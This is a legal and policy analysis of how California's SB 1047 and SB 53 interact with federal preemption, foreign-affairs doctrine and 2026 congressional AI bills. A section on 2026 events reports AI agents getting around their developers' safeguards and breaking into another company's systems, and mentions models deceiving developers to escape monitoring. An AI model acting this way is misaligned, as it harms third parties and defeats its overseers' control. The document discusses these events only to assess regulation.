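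### Negotiating with other countries

In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that it would be up to the federal government "to negotiate and confirm transnational adherence" to any rules on AI. Kwon pointed to three international statements the Biden administration had already joined: the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Seoul Declaration. Both claims correctly describe who negotiates, since the Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

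The objection matters only if a state's rules for companies can interfere with national diplomacy, since California was not proposing to negotiate with anyone. Such rules sometimes can, and courts have struck down state laws for that reason under the doctrine of foreign-affairs preemption, which three Supreme Court cases define.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon law that barred people in other countries from inheriting property in the state unless their governments gave Americans the same right and let the heirs keep the money. To apply it, Oregon's judges had to decide how far they could trust communist governments. The Supreme Court held that the state had intruded into foreign affairs, although the Justice Department had said that the law did not unduly interfere with American diplomacy. *Zschernig* is the broadest of the three cases because it did not require the state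 law to conflict with a federal law or policy. The Court has never struck down another state law for intrusion into foreign affairs alone.

In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), all nine justices agreed that federal law preempted a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma when they bid for state contracts. Three months after the state acted, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them depending on how Burma's government behaved. The president could not lift the state penalty, which weakened his bargaining position, and Japan and the European Union had complained about it.

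The third case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), is the most relevant because it concerned a California law requiring disclosure from companies that did business in the state. In 1999 California ordered insurers to publish details of policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust victims and their families could claim on them. President Clinton had meanwhile agreed with Germany that a voluntary international commission would handle such claims. The Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Justice David Souter wrote that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves", and that the law interfered with the president's conduct of foreign policy.

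A lawyer attacking SB 1047 could have used that sentence. In 2024 the Biden administration was relying mainly on voluntary promises from AI companies, some made at an international summit in Seoul, and California wanted to make similar conduct compulsory. But the insurance law obstructed a settlement the president had negotiated with another government about that government's history, whereas SB 1047 concerned the safety of products that companies were making in the United States. In Seoul, leading developers including OpenAI had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. A state law holding them to something like this promise would be hard to describe as an obstacle to the policy behind that promise.

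The bill was even less like the laws at issue in *Zschernig* and *Crosby*. It named no foreign country, and no Californian official would have had to pass judgement on one. The Ninth Circuit has been willing to use the broader version of the doctrine. In 2012, it struck down a Californian law that gave heirs of Armenian Genocide victims more time to sue insurers, because it thought the state's real purpose was to take a position on foreign policy. California's purpose in SB 1047 was to prevent disasters, which is a traditional responsibility of states.

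A state policy can survive a foreign-affairs challenge even if it involves dealing directly with a foreign government. California runs a joint market in carbon emission permits with the Canadian province of Quebec, and in 2020 a federal judge in Sacramento rejected the Trump administration's claim that the arrangement interfered with foreign affairs. But the judge who blocked New York's climate superfund act in September 2026 relied partly on the federal power over foreign affairs. That act charged companies for emissions worldwide, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated how developers made and released their own models.

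The bill's rules for computing clusters came closest to federal foreign policy. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some who were training powerful models. SB 1047's customer checks would have covered foreign customers too. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition warned that customers might leave American cloud providers because of such rules. A company could probably have collected one set of records for both governments. But if federal officials had decided to exempt customers in allied countries, a state rule that still covered them might have obstructed the federal plan. A court could have set the rule aside for those customers and left the bill's safety duties in force.

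The federal government can also override state AI law through international agreements. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that carried out a treaty with Britain on migratory birds, over Missouri's objection that the birds within its borders were the state's to regulate. If the United States had agreed on AI testing rules with other countries and Congress had enacted them, those rules would have overridden SB 1047 wherever the two conflicted. Lofgren and Eshoo were right that a state cannot secure other countries' cooperation, which limits what any state law can achieve, but that is no reason for a state to leave its own developers unregulated until such cooperation exists.

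### Export controls and the contest with China

Kwon added that the balance between open and closed models "involves complex trade-offs" with export controls and investment rules, which federal officials manage best. Publishing a model's weights makes them available in every country at once, so SB 1047's limits on release would have affected what foreigners could obtain. In most cases the state and federal rules would not have conflicted. California could not have permitted an export that federal law forbade, and a developer that held back a dangerous model to satisfy California would have broken no export rule.

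The harder case is a model that the federal government wants to spread. Kwon cited an article in which Sam Altman suggested sharing AI technology with allies and developing countries. In 2025 the Trump administration adopted a plan that encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly so that other countries would not depend on Chinese ones. If California had blocked such a model as too dangerous, the two governments would have disagreed about foreign policy. The plan would not have preempted the state's decision, because it was not a statute, but the president would have had a serious complaint.

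Andreessen Horowitz (2024) shared Kwon's worry about China, telling Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to add burdens. Two other groups warned of foreign competition in their letters without naming China. SIIA predicted that the bill would send users to less safe foreign models. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that weakening Californian companies would let countries with looser rules dominate the field. It added that those companies might otherwise build tools to defend against dangerous foreign models. Lehane later asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if California had held back its aerospace industry with its own regulations.

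Nearly all of these arguments would apply equally to the same bill in Congress. A month of safety testing delays a developer just as much whether a state or the federal government requires it. Only the claim about inconsistent standards is specific to state regulation, and in 2024 no other state had a law for SB 1047 to be inconsistent with.

The size of the loss also matters, but nobody estimated it. Andreessen Horowitz cited a finding that the computing power used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. On that trend, a developer whose next training run slipped by one month would be using about 11 percent less computing power than if it had stayed on schedule, and a three-month slip would mean about 30 percent less. A company that already ran the tests it had promised to run, as OpenAI said it did, would presumably have lost much less than a month.

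The bill might also have helped to preserve the American lead. It would have required developers to adopt "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", which Andreessen Horowitz's letter listed as a burden. A rival government that steals a leading model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. Weber supported the bill for this reason, saying that the theft of a powerful system by adversaries "would impose considerable risks on us all", according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*. The China argument therefore weighs against the parts of SB 1047 that might have delayed releases, but supports the parts on security.

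OpenAI's later proposals make it less clear what it meant by a single national policy. In March 2025 the company asked the Trump administration to protect developers from state AI laws in exchange for voluntarily sharing data with the government (Oliver Roberts, *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). Roberts, a law professor who supports preemption, also thinks states are "ill-equipped" to regulate AI where it involves national security and foreign affairs. But if weapons risks are serious enough to need the National Security Council, as Kwon implied, an arrangement that developers can decline seems inadequate.

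### Who can do what in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed federal institute, does work that no state does, and it can draw on the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies when it tests models. In 2025 it found security flaws in one of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI then fixed, and published a critical evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek. Developers take part by agreement, so the center has expertise but cannot require them to submit a model for testing.

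California, by contrast, requires developers to report, but the office that receives the reports does not test models, and nothing in SB 53 requires it to. The law assigned the reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, and where large developers send summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The office says reports must be compulsory because developers' voluntary ones are not consistent or sufficient.

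| Task | Federal government | California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for weapons risks | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, if the developer agrees | None; developers describe their own assessments |
| Receive reports of serious incidents | No duty specific to frontier developers since EO 14110 ended | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| Punish missing or false reports | General federal law only | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation |
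| Stop a release | Export controls, as in June 2026 | No power |

State and federal governments can work together on these risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state's emergency office or Attorney General may pass incident reports to the federal government. A state with no weapons specialists can therefore collect information under threat of a penalty and send it to federal experts. California also avoided the most direct clash with national defence, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government (Mayer Brown, 2025). SB 1047 had a narrower exception for conflicts with federal contracts.

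It is too early to say how well California does its part. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency office will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and no case under it seems to have become public by December 2026. His office's most visible work on frontier AI has been political. In a letter published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025), Rob Bonta urged congressional leaders to keep a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill and focus instead on "the national defense, and the wellbeing of American servicemembers".

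### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the company's safeguards and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Andreessen Horowitz had told Wiener in 2024 that SB 1047 was unnecessary because federal law already made large cyberattacks a crime. But hacking statutes punish people who act knowingly, so criminal law is of little use when no person intended the attack, and apparently nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

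SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force at the time, and it may not have applied. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require either death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way. If OpenAI did file a report, the law keeps it confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the state's system worked.

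SB 1047 would have covered such an event more clearly. Its definition of a safety incident included a covered model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General, who could have asked for the company's full safety protocol and compared it with what had happened. A federal law with the same definition would have worked equally well and covered Hugging Face's users in every state.

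Legislators and the White House both responded by asking companies to cooperate. Senator Scott Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and urged developers to agree to slow down, according to Wiener's office. They stressed that such an agreement would not replace state or federal action. They had no stronger option under SB 53, which does not let any official order a developer to pause. Trump's accord with six companies followed on 29 September, and the Justice Department's larger task force in November. The federal government had much more power to act against the companies than California did, including the export controls it had used in June, but it chose an agreement that no court can enforce.

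## Ways to divide frontier AI regulation between Congress and the states

Congress has more options than taking frontier AI away from the states or leaving it to them. A federal statute can limit state law completely, partly or for a few years, and a state can write its own law so that it gives way to a federal one. There are at least five arrangements:

- Under a federal ceiling, Congress sets the rule and states may not require more.
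- Under a federal floor, Congress sets a minimum and states may require more.
- Under fixed-term preemption, Congress blocks state laws for a set number of years, and states then regain their power unless Congress acts again.
- Under division by subject, Congress regulates some activities, such as training models, and states regulate others, such as how employers or hospitals use them.
- Under recognition, a state keeps its law but accepts compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own.

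Congress can combine these. A ceiling may cover only one subject, for example, or expire after a few years.

### The three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft to gather comments before introducing a bill (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Section 121 would have placed a three-year ban on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*).

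In return for the freeze on state law, developers would have had federal duties on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these duties with the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that both the freeze and the duties would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. The deadline would have given both sides a reason to negotiate again, since companies stood to lose their protection from state law and safety advocates stood to lose the federal rules.

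Lawyers and journalists disagreed about what the freeze covered. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would have frozen state rules on what developers do before deployment, but not state rules on the use of AI. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also says the wording could preempt all three. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), however, reported that it would not override them.

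Supporters wanted a single standard. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the country should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued for improving the draft rather than rejecting it. It objected that the government had used powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process.

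The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, would not accept limits on the states' power to protect workers. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft would turn the existing floor "into a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, 2026).

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected in a letter. Broadband Breakfast quotes their warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures". The fear is reasonable because a company could argue that almost any rule about a chatbot requires changes to how its developer trains it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, signed the letter and still opposed the freeze in December. Keith quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI," and attributes the three-year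 term to the later FRONTIER Act, but that bill has no time limit.

### A permanent ceiling on three subjects

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills, and on 23 July they introduced its frontier safety provisions as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Section 9 is narrower than the June freeze but permanent. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases of AI.

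The bill would impose federal duties in the same areas. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed verification organisation. States could still help with enforcement, as their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

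This answers most of the patchwork objection for frontier developers, who would write one framework and report to one federal office. It also gives the decision to a legislature that represents every state. Scott Peters, one of the eight House Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, co-sponsored the bill and praised its "clear, uniform" standards in an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. His sponsorship suggests at least one of the eight was serious about federal action.

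A permanent ceiling can become outdated, and this one would be hard to adjust. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the federal duties to those models. The ban on state incident-reporting rules has no computing threshold, so it would cover every AI developer. If a company lost control of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the FRONTIER Act would not require a report, and a state could not create a reporting duty aimed at such developers.

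It is also unclear whether the ban covers the laws that prompted it. "New" obligations could mean ones that a state creates after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive. Trahan's office wrote in its summary that the clause was aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The words "adopt or enforce" give some support to the office's reading, because they suggest that Congress meant to cover existing laws as well as future ones. But a court would give more weight to the bill's wording than to a sponsor's summary, so Congress should remove or define "new" if it wants to displace the three laws.

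### Turning the ceiling into a floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the ceiling into what she called "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but leave more protective ones in force. According to Broadband Breakfast, she had not released the full text ten days later. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her rewrite would also widen the duty to report incidents, and add disclosure and audit rules for companies whose AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

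A federal floor would protect people in the 47 states without a frontier law and let any state respond to a new danger while Congress deliberated, which answers the complaint that federal law moves too slowly. It would do much less to reduce the patchwork of state laws. A developer could still face stricter rules in several states, so a floor would not guarantee the harmonised standard that Schruers wants.

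A federal floor also does not answer the objection that California would be legislating for Ohio. Because states could exceed the federal minimum, the strictest state with a large enough market would have the final say on how careful developers must be, whereas a federal ceiling would leave that to Congress.

A federal floor could make stricter state laws easier to defend in court, because Congress can authorise state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Prudential Insurance v. Benjamin* (1946), a case about a state tax on insurers from other states. The Court requires Congress to make its permission unmistakably clear. If the final text expressly preserved stricter state duties on training, a law like SB 1047 would have a better defence against a Commerce Clause challenge than it had in 2024.

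Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center prefers a different route to uniformity. He told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct disagreements to ordinary conflict preemption. States could still add their own rules but would have less reason to.

Each version needs votes from the other party. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued in June that preempting state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise. Trahan will have a Democratic House majority in January, but her floor would still need Republican votes in the Senate. Obernolte has less time, because H.R. 9925 will lapse with this Congress on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. He said on 22 November that Congress could pass a bipartisan package before the end of the year, according to Townhall's *Governors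 Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026).

### Dividing the work by subject

The legislative framework that the White House issued on 20 March 2026 proposed dividing AI regulation by subject. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) describes the framework as creating no immediate duties. The framework would keep states out of regulating AI development because it considers development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

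The framework also asks Congress to respect the states' traditional police powers, according to OrangeSlices AI's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. California relied on those powers to pass SB 1047. The two recommendations are consistent only if preventing a disaster caused by a model's training falls outside a state's ordinary responsibility for public safety.

The National Governors Association's proposal of 22 November leaves more to the states. The federal government would oversee national and international risks, and states would govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). *Humans must stay in control* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists consumers, workers and children as the people states would protect. Two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina,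 and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah, led the work. *Governors Call for AI Action* (National Governors Association, 2026) presents the principles as guidance for the incoming Congress and as a way to make state laws more consistent.

The governors warned against federal overreach and said they would judge any preemption proposal against their existing principles of federalism, according to Townhall. They did not promise to leave frontier safety alone until Congress acts. Newsom, who did not lead the project, had made a different pitch in Washington four days earlier, offering an 85-page plan for regulating frontier AI in California as "a template" for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). He evidently expects California to keep regulating frontier developers.

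Division by subject fits the economics of spillovers better than the other arrangements because it leaves activities with mostly local effects to the states. But if Congress neglects its part, the states may not step in, which creates the same gap that Wiener complained about in 2024.

The boundary between development and use is also hard to draw. If a hospital retrains a model on its own X-rays, a state rule requiring it to test the result regulates both. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which counts as development, but the attack harmed another company much as a failure after release would have.

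### State law that accepts federal compliance

California has already adopted a limited form of recognition. SB 53 lets the Governor's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, even if it does not require reports to California. If a developer declares to the office that it will use the federal standard, the state treats the developer as complying with SB 53's reporting duty for as long as it meets that standard. A developer that breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53, so California can still seek a penalty.

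This arrangement needs no act of Congress and removes duplicate reports without lowering the standard. If every state with a frontier law designated the same federal rule, developers would have a single national procedure. But California would still decide whether the federal rule was good enough, and the law lets the office designate one without requiring it to.

SB 53's recognition of federal standards is narrow, since it does not cover the duty to publish a safety framework. It also depends on Congress or a federal agency producing something to recognise, and in 2026 no federal law required frontier developers as such to report incidents. Recognition does not address the objection that California should not decide how companies train models for the whole country, because the state still chooses which of its duties to relax.

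### SB 1047 under each arrangement

The table applies five arrangements to SB 1047 as if Newsom had signed it and its duties were in force when each arrangement took effect. The five are the June draft, the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Trahan's outline, the White House's division by subject and a recognition clause like SB 53's.

| SB 1047 duty | Three-year freeze | FRONTIER Act ceiling | Floor | Division by subject | Recognition |
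|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol; file compliance statements | Suspended | Barred | Stands if more protective | Barred | Stands |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Suspended | Barred | Stands if more protective | Barred | An equivalent federal report is enough |
| Yearly outside audit | Suspended | Barred | Stands if more protective | Barred | Stands |
| Reasonable care, release ban and shutdown capability | Suspended | Probably stands, but open to challenge | Probably stands | Barred | Stands |
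| Whistleblower protection | Unclear | Stands | Probably stands | Probably stands as employment law | Stands |
| Identify customers of computing clusters | Unclear | Probably stands | Probably stands | Probably barred | Stands |

The FRONTIER Act's ceiling would remove SB 1047's public reporting, which Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed in 2024, but would probably leave in place the duty of reasonable care, which they wanted California to leave to Congress. Section 9 covers only disclosure to others, assessment by outsiders and reports to government, so a state rule that a developer must test its own model and withhold a dangerous one falls outside it. The sponsors wrote the ceiling with SB 53 and its successors in mind, and none of those laws contains a duty of care.

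One exception in Section 9 lets states regulate the use of AI if they impose no duties on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A developer could reply that Congress therefore meant to keep states out of those subjects entirely. California could answer that these words limit only the exception, and that the ban itself still covers just three areas. California's reading of the text seems better to me.

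The other reply would rely on implied preemption. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. A developer might argue that a Californian ban on release would interfere with the Secretary's judgement. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda*, the airbag case, even though the statute's express preemption clause did not cover the lawsuit. But Section 8 does not mention state attorneys general. It is the exclusive route only for federal officials, who could no longer use export controls to stop a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, as they apparently did in June.

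Even if the duty of care survived, California would find it harder to enforce. SB 1047 entitled the Attorney General to see a developer's full protocol on request, and Section 9 would end that right. He would probably have to sue first and then obtain the document through discovery.

States could also still enforce their general laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Section 9 would not affect claims under laws that apply to every business, but it could bar a claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53's disclosure or reporting duties.

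The freeze would have suspended most of SB 1047 without repealing it, and a state can usually enforce a preempted law again when the federal bar ends. If Congress had enacted the June draft on 1 January 2027, the freeze would have ended on 1 January 2030. A developer that started training a model in 2029 would not have needed a Californian protocol then, but would have had to assess the danger and take reasonable care before releasing the model in 2030.

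### Who decides that a state law is more protective

Under a floor, most of the entries in the table depend on a comparison, and Trahan's outline, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, does not specify who would make it. Congress has answered that question in at least three ways in other fields.

For car emissions, California decides whether its standards are at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", and the EPA can reject that decision only if it is arbitrary. Congress added those words in 1977, letting the state accept a looser limit on one pollutant in exchange for a tighter limit on another. For financial privacy, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 preserves state laws that give consumers greater protection, but a federal agency, now the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, decides which laws qualify. Federal health-privacy rules preserve "more stringent" state laws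 and define the phrase, and courts apply the definition in disputes.

Each way of making the finding would favour someone. If states made it, few of their laws would fail. If the Commerce Department made it, the finding could change with each president, and EO 14365 has already directed the department to list "onerous" state AI laws. Courts are more independent, but a company might wait years for a ruling, and courts in different parts of the country might disagree.

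Congress would also have to decide whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties. Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, would have allowed 15 days for incident reports and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Compared with a federal law that had a 72-hour deadline and weaker whistleblower protection, the bill would be looser on reports and stricter on whistleblowers. A court comparing individual duties would keep the whistleblower rule and set aside the 15-day deadline. If it compared whole laws, it would have to weigh the slower reporting against the right to sue. Trahan's outline also leaves unclear what happens to a state law that exactly matches the federal one, so developers cannot tell whether they would still have to file in three states.

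Duties of reasonable care are harder to compare than deadlines or audit schedules, and a stricter rule does not always protect people better. Supporters of SB 1047 thought that limits on releasing open models would keep dangerous tools from terrorists, while Lofgren thought the limits would harm research and add little safety. A judge or official would have to settle that disagreement before deciding whether such a rule was "more protective."
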